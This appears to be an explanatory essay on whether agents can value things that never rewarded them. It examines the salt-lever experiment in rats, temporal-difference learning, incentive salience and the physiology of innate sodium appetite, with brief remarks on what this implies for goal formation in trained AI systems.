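# Motivation without reward history and what it implies for goal formation in learned agents

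## What it means to want something without having been rewarded for it

Motivation without reward history means that an animal or artificial agent pursues something that has never rewarded it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) reported that rats learned to shrink from a metal lever because it always came before a mouthful of disgustingly salty water, yet rushed to the lever and gnawed it the first time they needed salt. They had not yet tasted salt while they needed it, so all their memories of it were bad, and it is not obvious where the attraction came from.

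Much of the neuroscience of motivation rests on the idea that animals come to value what has rewarded them, and engineers train artificial agents with methods based on the same idea. If it were the whole truth, whoever controls an agent's rewards would also determine what the agent can come to value. Some researchers doubt that the link is so direct. Alex Turner, for example, has argued that reward shapes a trained system without necessarily becoming its goal. How much the rats' behavior adds to that doubt depends on exactly what the idea is taken to claim, so we first need to define some terms.

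### Reward, reinforcement and two kinds of learning

A dog's owner keeps biscuits in a tin, and the dog gets a biscuit after the tin rattles. The biscuit is the outcome (or unconditioned stimulus), and the rattle is a cue (or conditioned stimulus) because it has come to predict the biscuit. Reward, strictly speaking, is the signal that registers how good the biscuit was and drives learning, not the biscuit or the rattle. This signal is innate in a dog and designed by somebody in a machine. Reinforcement is the resulting change in the learner, which becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that was followed by reward.

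Everyday speech, and plenty of neuroscience, uses "reward" to mean the biscuit itself. That works as long as the biscuit is always equally good, but it is confusing in the case of the rats, because the salt water stayed the same while its goodness changed.

If a biscuit follows the rattle whatever the dog does, the dog can learn only that the rattle predicts a biscuit. This is called Pavlovian learning, after Ivan Pavlov. If the biscuit comes only when the dog sits, the dog can also learn that sitting produces biscuits, which is instrumental learning. Edward Thorndike studied instrumental learning in cats that had to solve puzzles. He concluded that animals repeat actions that have pleasant results and drop those that have unpleasant ones, a rule he called the law of effect. The rats' lever was a Pavlovian cue, because the salt water arrived in their mouths whatever they did.

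Animals also learn without reward. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Edward Tolman and others showed that animals pick up associations between neutral things, and facts about places they have merely explored, and use them later. A dog can learn that the tin is beside the sink without being fed there. Such learning explains how the rats could know that the lever meant salt, but not how they came to value it.

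### The value function and the prediction error

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that grew partly out of these experiments, puts the matter into arithmetic. Its central quantity is the value function, V, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. Reward that comes later counts for less:

V(now) = the expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at this moment, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, while γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how steeply delay reduces worth. The agent cannot add up this sum directly, since most of it lies in the future. It starts from a guess and corrects the guess at each step by means of a prediction error, δ (delta), the reward received plus what the agent now expects, minus what it expected before:

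δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

new V(now) = V(now) + αδ

The learning rate α (alpha) determines how far each error moves the estimate.

Suppose a biscuit gives the dog a reward of 1, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, and the dog begins with no expectations. On the first day the rattle changes nothing, because nothing it leads to has any value yet. The biscuit then produces an error of 1, which raises the value of having a biscuit to 0.5. On the second day the rattle leads to a situation already worth 0.5, so the error at the rattle is 0.45 and the rattle's value rises to 0.225. Over many days, value spreads back from the outcome to the cue, until the biscuit settles at 1, the rattle settles at 0.9, and the errors disappear.

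The main evidence that learning depends on prediction error, and not just on the rattle and biscuit occurring close together, is an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin found in rats in the late 1960s. Once one cue fully predicts an outcome, an animal learns almost nothing about a second cue presented alongside it. If the owner starts switching on a lamp whenever the tin rattles, the dog learns little about the lamp, because the biscuit is no longer a surprise. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built this dependence on surprise into a model of learning in 1972, and in the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the model from whole trials to successive moments. The formula above comes from their version, called temporal difference (TD) learning.

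The formula changes V only through an error. Nothing in it represents whether the dog is hungry. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Bases* that the standard theory treats the amount of reward in each outcome as fixed, although for a living animal it changes with the state of the body. They note that a TD learner in the rats' position, suddenly in need of salt, would keep avoiding the lever until repeated deliveries of salt water had turned out unexpectedly good.

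### Stored values and worked-out values

The 0.9 attached to the rattle is a stored number that summarises the dog's past experience but doesn't record whether the rattle leads to biscuits or a walk. Theorists call this kind of learning model-free and the stored values cached. Model-based learning instead uses a representation of what leads to what. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe cached values, which come from past experience, as retrospective, and model-based values, which are calculated when needed, as prospective.

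Model-free and model-based learners behave differently when the value of an outcome changes, which psychologists call revaluation. Suppose the dog has eaten biscuits from another source and they made it ill. A purely model-free dog still comes at the next rattle, because the value of 0.9 hasn't changed. A model-based dog works out that the rattle means a biscuit and that biscuits are now unpleasant, so it stays in its basket.

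Having a model probably explains part of the rats' behavior, but not all of it. The sick dog had learned from direct experience that biscuits were bad, whereas the rats had no such information about salt. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) note in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that both model-based and cached predictions often assume an outcome will be about as good as it was in the past. A rat with a perfect model of its cage and an accurate memory of its own reactions would therefore have predicted that the lever led to salt and the salt to disgust, and kept away.

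Robinson and Berridge therefore distinguish remembering what an outcome is like from remembering how good it was. The rats could use the link between the lever and saltiness, but they remembered the taste only as unpleasant, so something had to score it again based on what their bodies now lacked. An evaluator is a mechanism that scores outcomes as good or bad and that the agent did not learn from reward. An animal's evaluator is innate, while a machine's is built by its designers.

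### Dopamine, "wanting" and "liking"

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons release into several parts of the brain, including the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain that is important for motivation. These neurons mostly fire slowly, with occasional rapid bursts. *Parallels and Overlap* (Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman, 2018) explains that each burst briefly raises the amount of dopamine at its destination. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this activity in macaques closely resembled δ. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue for reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not react to a fully expected reward. There is also causal evidence, since stimulating dopamine neurons in rats can undo blocking, as one would expect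 if the burst acts as an error that drives learning.

The match has limits. Dudhabhate and Costa note that dopamine in the accumbens climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, and that dopamine contributes to learning without reinforcement. They expect the theory to need major repair or replacement. One departure from the theory is close to the rats' case. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) measured dopamine in rats that had learned a cue for food and then eaten their fill. The cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, before the rats had experienced it again with the food they no longer needed. If the response depended on a single value stored with the cue, it should not have changed without that experience.

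"Wanting" and "liking" also carry quotation marks in this literature because they are technical terms. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is what makes a cue or an outcome attractive and worth working for. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction when the outcome arrives. Researchers can observe "liking" in animals that cannot report it, since rats, like human infants, lick their lips or put out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. They infer "wanting" from approach and effort, and it need not involve conscious desire. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe cocaine users who pressed a button for a very low dose of cocaine more often than a button for salt solution, while insisting that both were placebo (the salt experiment was Mike Robinson's).

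### Three readings of one claim

The claim under test is that an agent values only what has rewarded it. The neuroscientist Roy Wise came close to stating this in 2012, in a passage that Robinson and Berridge quote. He argued that the sight of food or a lever can cause craving only after the animal has associated it with the reinforcing effects of the food or drug, so that "yesterday's reinforcing effects" establish "today's cravings". According to Zhang and colleagues, Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Montague expressed a similar view mathematically by equating the "wanting" of a cue with its cached temporal-difference (TD) value. On this view, if the value of a cue's outcome changes, how much the animal wants the cue can change only after it experiences the outcome again.

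Robinson and Berridge also cite Schultz for a sentence about unrewarded trials lowering the prediction of reward, which seems less fair. That sentence, in *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013), is limited to situations "governed only by experienced rewards", and Schultz then turns to other situations. In some tasks, a run of unrewarded trials makes reward more likely on the next trial. The dopamine response to the reward then shrinks as the run lengthens, as it should if the prediction draws on knowledge of the task. Wise is the better representative, though even he was writing only about cravings for food and drugs.

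People who assert or deny the claim may mean quite different things by it. On the strict reading, which is the most natural reading of the words, an agent values only states in which it has itself received reward. One clear case of an animal seeking something that has never rewarded it would refute this. A dog that begs for a biscuit of an unfamiliar shape already counts against it, and probably few people would defend the strict reading when pressed.

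On the looser, generalization reading, an agent values only what its learning extends from states in which it received reward, so it can want a new biscuit that looks and smells like the old ones. An animal would refute this reading if it pursued something despite everything it had learned about that thing, and did not show the same interest in other things that resembled past rewards just as closely. The second condition matters because a defender of the reading can appeal to more distant similarities. An animal that has often been hungry and thirsty may have learned that things taste better when the body lacks something, and a lack of sodium may feel a little like hunger. But that learning would not direct a rat to any particular thing, so if a new need sends it to salt specifically, its past rewards do not explain the choice.

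On the evaluator reading, an agent values only what some evaluator would score as good, whether or not the agent has met it. The salt-seeking rats are consistent with this reading, provided that salt does taste good to a rat that lacks it. An agent would refute the reading if it correctly anticipated an outcome and kept pursuing it even though its evaluator scored that outcome as neutral or bad. The anticipation must be correct because otherwise any mistake would count as a refutation, such as a dog picking up a bar of soap shaped like a biscuit.

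The evaluator reading risks being circular. If the only sign that an evaluator approves of something is that the animal pursues it, the reading can never fail. An experimenter needs a separate measure, such as a rat's facial reactions or, in an artificial agent, the reward function its designers wrote. A brain may well contain several evaluators, including one that approves when the face shows disgust, but this only helps the reading if one can say in advance which evaluator it is and how to measure it.

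Neither the evaluator reading nor the generalization reading implies the other, so evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other. Learning can spread to things that an evaluator would reject, as with the soap. An evaluator can also approve of things that nothing in the agent's rewarded past would lead it to, as with the salt.

### What a valid test needs

To test for motivation without reward history, the animal must be in a state of need it has never felt before. Hunger is therefore a poor choice. A dog responds more eagerly to the rattle of a biscuit tin when hungry than when full, but it has eaten biscuits in both states hundreds of times. It could have learned a separate value for the rattle in each state, so past learning could explain the difference. Salt deficiency works well because laboratory rats ordinarily get all the sodium they need and may never lack it.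 Robinson and Berridge say they used it because a rat cannot have learned what salt is worth in a condition it has never been in.

A rise in value is also better evidence than a fall. An animal that has eaten its fill may lose interest in a food cue only because its situation now differs from the one in which it learned, so the old response carries over less well. Zhang and colleagues mention this as one explanation others have offered for such declines. It could hardly explain why an animal runs towards something it used to avoid.

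The animal's response to its first encounter with the cue in the new state is the measurement that counts, because by the tenth encounter it may have learned something from the previous nine, such as that the lever is pleasant to chew.

Finally, the experimenter must withhold the outcome, because a single taste of salt that has become delicious produces a large positive δ, and from then on ordinary learning can account for growing interest in the lever. Withholding the salt also produces errors. If the lever's stored value is −0.9 and nothing follows it, δ is 0 − (−0.9), or +0.9, and each such presentation moves the value part of the way up towards zero. These errors can make a bad cached value neutral but not good, and they have not yet changed it at all when the lever first appears.

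## Rats that suddenly seek a signal for salt they had found disgusting

Robinson and Berridge squirted a 9 per cent salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the mouths of twelve female laboratory rats. Rats will not normally drink this solution, and it made these rats gape in disgust, but they could not refuse it because it came through an implanted tube. Through the same tube, Robinson and Berridge gave them sugar water, which rats like.

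Before each liquid arrived, a metal lever slid out of the cage wall. The salt and sugar levers came out of opposite walls, each with a different sound, such as a tone. A third lever, which nothing followed, served as a control. Steven Byrnes writes in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* that the salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as it withdrew.

The rats soon learned which lever was which. They went up to the sugar lever and nibbled it, but rarely approached the control lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. One night, after at least 50 pairings of levers and liquids, the experimenters injected the rats with furosemide, a drug that makes the body lose sodium in urine, and deoxycorticosterone, which imitates a hormone that the body releases when it is short of sodium. By the next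 day the rats craved salt, as far as anyone knew, for the first time in their lives.

The salt lever then appeared ten times with no liquid. The experimenters brought the liquids back only in the second half of the session. They also showed the rats the levers without liquid two days earlier, when the rats were in their normal condition, and five days later, when the rats had recovered.

### What the rats did

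The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling the metal, and they pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. All of them stayed within 8 centimetres of it after that first appearance. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever came out. Dayan and Berridge point out that the rats gained nothing from this, since the lever did not taste of salt and pressing it had never produced any.

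The rats still approached the sugar lever eagerly, but no more than usual, and they still ignored the control lever. The missing liquid does not explain their changed response to the salt lever, because two days earlier that lever had also appeared with nothing after it, and the rats had avoided it.

More than 80 per cent of the rats also showed "liking" reactions to the salt lever, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new state. The timing suggests that this anticipated pleasure was not a reward that taught the rats to approach, because they approached as soon as they saw the lever, and the "liking" reactions came near the end of its appearance, when the salt would have been due.

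When the salt water returned in the second half of the session, it produced about forty times as many "liking" reactions as on any earlier day and fewer than half as many signs of disgust. Yet the rats' interest in the lever did not grow further. A TD learner's interest should have started to grow only then. Perhaps the rats were already as interested in the lever as they could be, in which case we can infer little from the lack of growth.

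That night the experimenters offered the rats a weaker, 3 per cent salt solution in their home cages. The rats drank an average of 20.67 ml, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state, which confirmed that the injections had worked. Their intake fell back to normal over the next two to five days.

In the last test, after the rats had recovered, the salt lever lost most of its attraction and the rats partly returned to avoiding it. They had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since the day they craved it, so their most recent memories of what followed the lever were good. Those experiences would have raised a single stored value. But by then the rats had tasted the salt both with and without the need, so they could have stored a separate value for each state. The return to avoidance is therefore weaker evidence than the first approach, which separate stored values cannot explain.

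### What happened in the brain

Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that many neurons produce after a period of strong activity, in 21 other rats. Staining brain slices for Fos allows researchers to count the cells that were recently active. The rats were in four groups. One group needed salt and saw the salt lever, another needed salt but saw no lever and tasted nothing, and a third needed salt and tasted it. The last group was in its normal state and served as the baseline.

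Rats that both needed salt and saw the lever had by far the most Fos in the nucleus accumbens. The count was 1,700 per cent above baseline in the front half of the medial shell of the accumbens, and more than 450 per cent above baseline in the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain from which dopamine neurons project to the accumbens. The need alone produced smaller increases in fewer places, and Dayan and Berridge note that it produced no significant increase in the ventral tegmental area.

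Circuits involved in motivation were unusually active in rats that had just encountered the lever while needing salt, but these results do not show what the activity did. Fos builds up over many minutes, so it cannot distinguish neurons that responded to the sight of the lever from those that became active while the rat gnawed it. It also does not show whether a cell released dopamine, or whether the rats would have behaved differently without the activity. The groups were small, about five rats each on average, and the increase in the orbitofrontal cortex was not statistically significant, although the paper's summary lists it with the others.

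Robinson and Berridge attribute the high Fos counts to the combination of lever and need, but they describe no group that saw the salt lever without needing salt. The counts alone therefore cannot rule out that a lever with a strong past association raises activity in these regions regardless of the rat's state.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory largely fills the gap. Amy Tindell and colleagues (2009) recorded the firing of individual neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives much of the output of the accumbens. As Zhang and colleagues describe the design, rats learned that one tone came before very salty water, another before sugar water and a third before nothing. During training, only the sugar tone made the neurons fire strongly. The experimenters then induced a need for sodium overnight and played the tones without any liquid. The salt tone now made the neurons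 fire at least as strongly as the sugar tone did, while responses to the other two tones did not increase. Because Tindell and colleagues had played the salt tone both with and without the sodium need, they could show that neither the salt tone nor the need alone was enough to produce the strong firing.

The tones filled the whole cage and gave the rats nothing to walk up to or gnaw, so the neurons' firing could not have been a by-product of the rats handling the cue. It is less clear whether the firing reflected a change from bad to good. Zhang and colleagues concede that a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so the recordings may show only that the tone went from not wanted to wanted. The evidence that a cue can go all the way from repulsive to attractive depends on the rats' behaviour towards the lever.

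There is some evidence that the lever did not set off a burst of dopamine. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured rapid dopamine release in the accumbens while using sodium depletion to make a strong salt solution attractive. The response to the salt itself changed with the rats' need, whatever their previous experience, but the response to a cue for salt developed only after the rats had extensive experience of the salt as something good. This is compatible with the behavioural result, since a rat might approach a cue without such a burst, but it means that the Fos counts should not be read as evidence of one.

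### Earlier experiments with levers, flavours and places

Researchers had known for decades that rats could draw on what they had learned about salt when they later came to need sodium. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes an experiment that E. E. Krieckhaus and Wolf published in 1968. They trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever for a drink. Three groups received solutions of different sodium salts, and the other three received potassium chloride, calcium chloride or plain water. The experimenters then depleted all six groups of sodium, let them drink as much water as they liked, and gave them back the lever, which no longer delivered anything. Rats that had earned any of the sodium salts pressed two to three times as often as the rest.

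Two other groups had trained with sodium chloride or water and took the test without a sodium deficiency. They pressed no more than the depleted rats that had never earned sodium. So the rats pressed more only when they both needed salt and remembered it, and the potassium and calcium groups show that not every mineral solution produced the effect.

However, these rats had been thirsty when they learned to press, and every solution had relieved their thirst at least a little. They therefore had a history of reward with the lever, and only the extra pressing by rats that had received sodium needs explaining. It is also unclear what the rats expected the lever to do. A later experiment by Anthony Dickinson suggests that such rats may press simply because they are in a cage where salt used to arrive.

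Other experiments used flavours. In 1978 O. K. Fudim paired an almond or banana flavour with salt, then used formalin to make the rats need sodium. They drank more of the flavour that had come with salt, although it now contained none. Berridge and Jay Schulkin (1989) did something similar with sour and bitter tastes. Rats that lacked sodium readily drank the taste that had come with salt, and they also showed "liking" reactions to it. But a rat tastes the flavour and the salt in the same mouthful, so the two may merge into one experience, and a rat that drinks the flavour later may be responding to part of the original mixture. A metal lever has nothing in common with the taste of salt, so a rat can be attracted to it only because of what it predicts.

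Using a place as the signal also avoids that problem. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, Stouffer and White (2005) let rats drink salt solution in one compartment of a box and water in another on alternate days. The rats were thirsty but not short of sodium. When they could later move freely between the compartments, with nothing to drink in either, rats that now lacked sodium preferred the salt side and the others preferred the water side. The preferences reversed when Stouffer and White switched which rats lacked sodium, so the rats had not simply formed a lasting liking for one side.

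*The Neurobiology of Latent Learning in the Rat using Salt Appetite* (Stouffer, 2006) also examined which parts of the brain the task requires. The rats needed an intact pathway between the entorhinal cortex and the dorsal hippocampus, regions important for memory, to learn and remember which compartment had salt. Their ordinary preference for the side with water depended on a different pathway. This is roughly what one would expect if the rats stored the salt's location separately from any value they attached to that place.

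These experiments leave open whether the rats found the cues attractive or were only looking for relief from an unpleasant state. A rat that walks to the salt side of a box might be doing either. The lever experiment is more informative, because a rat that gnaws a metal lever and licks its lips seems to be attracted to the lever itself. The earlier cues had also been neutral, mildly good, or at worst unpleasant to taste, whereas Robinson and Berridge began with something that the rats actively fled.

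### Could earlier learning explain it?

The most serious doubt is whether the rats' need was new. They had always eaten laboratory food, which contains some salt, and Byrnes suggests that they may occasionally have been slightly short of sodium. If so, a rat might have noticed that faintly salty food was better than usual at such times, and extended this rule to a much stronger need and a much saltier liquid. Spector concedes that one cannot completely exclude earlier experience of the taste of salt in the older experiments, but he considers it safe to assume that those rats had never tasted pure salt solutions or recovered from a deficiency by eating salt.

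This explanation would require the rats to have learned the rule from small differences in the flavour of their ordinary food, and then to have applied it despite at least 50 recent and disgusting experiences with the lever. They would also have needed to experience both a salty taste and a shortage of sodium, which tend to exclude each other because the food that tasted salty also kept them from running short. Wild rats would have plenty of opportunity to learn such a rule, since many land animals live with a chronic mild shortage of sodium, according to *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*.

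Experience does affect the appetite for salt, which is one reason to take the objection seriously. *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* reports that drinking only strong salt water for a day lastingly reduced rats' appetite for salt. It also cites evidence that repeated sodium depletion makes rats drink more salt water. The rats in the lever experiment had received many mouthfuls of strong salt water and, as far as we know, had never been depleted. If these findings apply to them, their known experience should have made them less eager for salt.

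Byrnes does not think earlier learning is the most likely explanation, but he considers it worth checking, and that seems right. One way to check would be to raise rats on food without a salty taste, deliver their sodium directly to the stomach, and then repeat the lever experiment. If they still rushed to the lever, that would rule out earlier learning as the explanation.

### Could the sugar lever, arousal or chance explain it?

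The rats had also learned that a metal lever can be a good thing, because one lever was followed by sugar. Before the main experiment, three quarters of the rats had also encountered another lever that signaled a sugar pellet. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that this may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive, but they reply that the sugar lever did not make the control lever more attractive.

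That reply is only partly convincing. The control lever predicted nothing, whereas the salt and sugar levers both predicted a squirt of liquid into the mouth, so the rats may have regarded those two as more alike. A better control would have been a lever that predicted another nasty liquid, such as a bitter one. That lever should have stayed repulsive if the change was specific to salt.

Even so, the sugar lever cannot explain why the rats changed when they did. They already knew about it at the first test, when they were still avoiding the salt lever. Their experience with sugar may well explain why they showed their new interest by nibbling metal, but something else had to make the salt lever interesting. The older experiments with flavours and places also found effects of sodium need without any sugar lever.

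The injections may also have made the rats more excitable, or thirsty enough to want any liquid. Thirst is plausible because furosemide makes animals lose water as well as sodium. But general excitement should have increased their interest in the control lever, which they continued to ignore. Thirst should have made the sugar lever more attractive, since it also came before a drink. Interest in that lever did not increase, but the rats were already so keen on it that there may have been little room for a rise. The experiment by Krieckhaus and Wolf provides better evidence against thirst. Their depleted rats could drink freely before the test, and those trained with water, potassium or calcium pressed less than those trained with sodium.

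Twelve rats is a small sample. For the immediate approach to the salt lever, Robinson and Berridge report a p-value of 0.038, which means that a change at least this large would appear in about 4 per cent of such experiments if the need had no effect. That would be weak evidence on its own, but the result for grasping and nibbling was stronger, at 0.008. Each rat was also compared with itself, and nearly all of them went from fleeing the lever to gnawing it, so a larger sample would mainly give a more precise estimate of the effect's size.

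The order of the tests is a more reasonable worry than the number of rats, because all twelve were tested first in their normal state, then in need of salt and then after recovery, and no separate group received dummy injections. Stress from the injections or the passage of time could in principle have contributed. But neither would easily explain why the rats ran to the salt lever while their behaviour towards the other two stayed the same.

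### Has anyone repeated it?

As of December 2026, no other laboratory appears to have published a direct replication of the lever experiment, successful or not, although the result is often discussed. The evidence for the complete reversal, from fleeing a cue to gnawing it, therefore comes from one group of twelve rats, and the best supporting neural evidence comes from the same laboratory.

Some later work is similar but does not test the same thing. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes recordings from dopamine neurons in six rats, once when they lacked sodium and once when they did not. The same tone came before every drink, which was sugar water three times out of four and salt water otherwise. Because the tone did not predict which drink was coming, the rats' response to it could not show whether a cue for salt had changed in value.

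The broader finding is much better supported. Several laboratories, using levers, flavours and compartments, have found that rats with a new sodium deficiency seek out things they had earlier associated with salt, before they taste salt again. This finding would hold even if the lever experiment exaggerated how far rats' response to a hated cue can reverse. However, the rats' past experiences in those studies were not as bad, so the results are weaker evidence against explanations based on reward.

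### What this means for the three readings

If the result is sound, the strict reading is false, because the rats pursued the salt lever even though it had only ever preceded a taste that disgusted them. Eating salty food earlier in life does not change this, because applying what they learned from food pellets to a metal lever and a mouthful of brine is already generalization.

The generalization reading is harder to dismiss because it allows learning to spread from past rewards. But everything the rats are known to have learned about the salt lever gave them reason to avoid it. Their experience with rewarding levers might have drawn them to it, but that experience gave them no interest in the control lever and had not attracted them to the salt lever before they needed salt. Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats were also selective. They pressed more if pressing had earlier given them sodium than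 if it had given them other solutions that also relieved their thirst. The generalization reading could still be right if rats learn from ordinary food that salt is good when they lack it. We cannot exclude this until someone raises rats without that opportunity, but it seems unlikely, and the salt lever result counts heavily against the reading.

The evaluator reading fits the result well. The rats' facial reactions showed that the salt water tasted good to them once they lacked sodium, so they had pursued a cue for something their own evaluator would rate as good, before they had a chance to find this out. It would have been a problem for the evaluator reading if the rats had gnawed the lever and then gaped at the salt.

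## How innate appetites recognise what the body needs

Salt tastes good to a rat only when the rat lacks sodium, so something in the rat must detect the shortage and change its reaction to the taste. Physiologists have traced much of this mechanism, from the kidneys to the tongue. By removing its parts one at a time, they can determine fairly exactly what this innate evaluator responds to.

### From losing sodium to drinking salt

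Land animals constantly lose sodium in urine and sweat. Sodium holds water in the blood, so blood volume falls when sodium runs low. The kidneys then release an enzyme that starts production of the hormone angiotensin II, which causes the adrenal glands to release another hormone, aldosterone. Aldosterone makes the kidneys retain more sodium. But as *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* points out, this cannot reduce the losses to zero, so the animal must eventually find salt. The two hormones also act on the brain, where they produce the appetite for salt.

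Aldosterone acts on a small group of cells in the hindbrain, the HSD2 neurons. They are named after an enzyme that breaks down cortisol and similar hormones, which would otherwise occupy aldosterone's receptors. Gasparini, Peltekian and colleagues (2024), in *Aldosterone-induced salt appetite requires HSD2 neurons*, estimated that a mouse has about 240 of them and a human about 1,000. Angiotensin II acts mainly on the subfornical organ, a forebrain structure whose neurons respond to the composition of the blood. Both groups of neurons connect to another forebrain region, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. Mice lick for salt when experimenters activate the HSD2 neurons' endings there.

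The animal also has to recognise salt. Some taste cells on the tongue contain the epithelial sodium channel, a pore that lets sodium into the cell and so triggers a signal. *Neural Circuits Underlying Salt-Taste Valence* (Yameng Zhang, 2026) reports that weak salt solutions act on sodium-specific receptors, while strong ones also activate bitter and sour pathways. This is presumably why very salty water normally disgusts rats.

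The appetite develops slowly. After a furosemide injection, rats lose nearly all the sodium they will lose within two hours. Yet in an experiment described in the sodium appetite review, rats drank only 4 ml of a fairly strong salt solution three hours after the injection, 6 ml after twelve hours and 10 ml after a day. None of the hormone levels or other bodily signs that the experimenters measured matched this pattern. After a day, the rats drank more than they needed. *Matching salt intake to physiological need in rats using foraging protocols* puts the typical excess at two to three times the sodium lost, although rats that get their salt from food or have to work for it come much closer to the amount they need.

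### Removing one link at a time

Stellar's *Salt appetite* describes experiments in which Alan Epstein's laboratory blocked two hormones in rats. Blocking the action of aldosterone in the brains of sodium-depleted rats halved the amount of salt they drank, and so did blocking the production of angiotensin II. Blocking both abolished the appetite, although the rats were just as short of sodium as before. Rats without adrenal glands make no aldosterone, and blocking angiotensin II alone abolished their salt appetite, even though they die if they do not take in salt.

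The hormones also produce an appetite for salt in rats that have plenty of sodium. After small doses of angiotensin II and a substitute for aldosterone, such rats ran eagerly down a runway for drops of 3 per cent salt water, though neither substance had much effect alone. The brain therefore responds to a pair of hormones that normally accompany a lack of sodium, so a rat can also lack sodium without wanting salt.

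Gasparini and colleagues used a toxin to kill most of the HSD2 neurons in mice, then infused the mice with aldosterone, which ordinarily makes them drink salt water. These mice drank little or none. Killing a larger group of neighbouring neurons did not have this effect, and the one mouse that kept more than half of its HSD2 neurons drank as much salt water as normal mice. The salt appetite that aldosterone produces therefore seems to depend on a couple of hundred HSD2 neurons.

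That result does not extend to every kind of sodium appetite. Silencing the HSD2 neurons of mice depleted of sodium by furosemide reduced their salt intake but did not stop it, probably because angiotensin II was still acting elsewhere. Mice that lacked the main angiotensin receptor throughout the body had no appetite for salt after depletion, and removing the receptor from the subfornical organ alone reduced intake by about three quarters. Researchers also disagree about whether activity in the HSD2 neurons is enough to produce the appetite. *Brain sodium sensing for regulation of thirst, salt appetite, and blood pressure* concludes that it is not, but Gasparini and colleagues found that stimulating these neurons continuously made mice drink much more salt water and no more plain water.

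The drug amiloride blocks the sodium channel on the tongue, so depleted rodents still have the shortage and the hormones but can't recognise salt. Spector reports that the drug eliminates their extra salt licking, as does deleting the channel from their taste cells. Humans may differ, since amiloride has little effect on how salt tastes to them.

Harvey Grill and colleagues cut the connections between the brainstem and the forebrain in rats. These rats do not seek food, but they still swallow or reject liquids that drip into their mouths, and they accept sugar water when hungry but not when full. After sodium depletion, however, they did not swallow more salt water or show the facial reactions of "liking" that intact rats show. The HSD2 neurons and the first relay for taste are both in the hindbrain, but the forebrain has to take part before a lack of sodium can make salt taste good.

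### The evidence that the appetite is innate

In 1936 Curt Richter reported that rats whose adrenal glands he had removed kept themselves alive by drinking large amounts of strong salt water. That doesn't prove the appetite is innate, because Richter measured what the rats drank over whole days, which gave them time to notice that they felt better after drinking salt. Epstein and Stellar addressed this problem in 1955 by letting the deficiency build up before they offered any salt solution. In a one-hour test, the rats drank unusually large amounts straight away.

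In 1965, P. J. Handal gave sodium-depleted rats their first salt solution and measured their licking. As Spector recounts, the rats licked vigorously within seconds of tasting sodium chloride, whether the solution was weak or so strong that rats normally avoid it. They did the same for sodium bicarbonate but almost ignored potassium chloride and calcium chloride. Rats that were not depleted licked little of the sodium chloride. The body cannot absorb useful amounts of sodium in a few seconds, so the rats cannot have learned during the test that the solution helped.

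These animals had eaten salty laboratory food all their lives, so earlier learning might explain their behaviour, as in the lever experiment. Young animals provide some evidence against this explanation. According to *Salt appetite consequent on sodium depletion in the suckling rat pup*, sodium-depleted pups drink more 3 per cent salt solution before they reach weaning age, and will lick solid salt tablets even when dehydrated. The pups had already consumed some sodium in milk, but they had had little chance to learn that salty food relieves a salt deficiency.

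The appetite can also drive learned actions, not just reflexes of the mouth. Quartermain, Miller and Wolf taught rats to press a bar for water, depleted them of sodium, and then changed the liquid to salt water. The rats pressed at high rates within ten minutes, and the more sodium they had lost, the more they pressed. Depleted rats that still received water pressed very little. The salt was rewarding from the start, so the rats could learn to press for it through ordinary instrumental learning.

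It is less clear how far this applies to people. Stellar retells the case of a three-year-old boy who licked the salt off crackers, ate it by the spoonful and whose first word was "salt". Doctors put him on a low-salt hospital diet and he died within a week. Tumours had destroyed his adrenal glands, so like Richter's rats he had been keeping himself alive by eating salt. But he may have been ill for a long time, and he could have learned that salt made him feel better. *The Sodium Priority Hypothesis* notes that researchers have shown sodium appetite less consistently in humans than in other animals. Kittens do not seem to have this appetite, perhaps because meat supplies enough sodium.

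Rats cannot innately recognise everything they need. Galef and Whiskin (2008), in *Use of social information by sodium- and protein-deficient rats*, note that rats can easily identify sodium when they lack it, but not protein. A rat that lacks protein has to rely more on learning, from its own meals or from other rats.

### It responds to the taste of sodium

Lithium chloride tastes almost the same to a rat as ordinary salt, probably because the sodium channel on the tongue also lets lithium in. *Salt Sensation and Regulation* describes the channel as highly selective for sodium and lithium over potassium and similar substances. Lithium does not correct a sodium deficiency, and enough of it makes rats ill. Yet sodium-depleted rats with no experience of lithium accept it as readily as salt. Their innate evaluator scores it as good, although they can learn to avoid it once it has made them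 ill.

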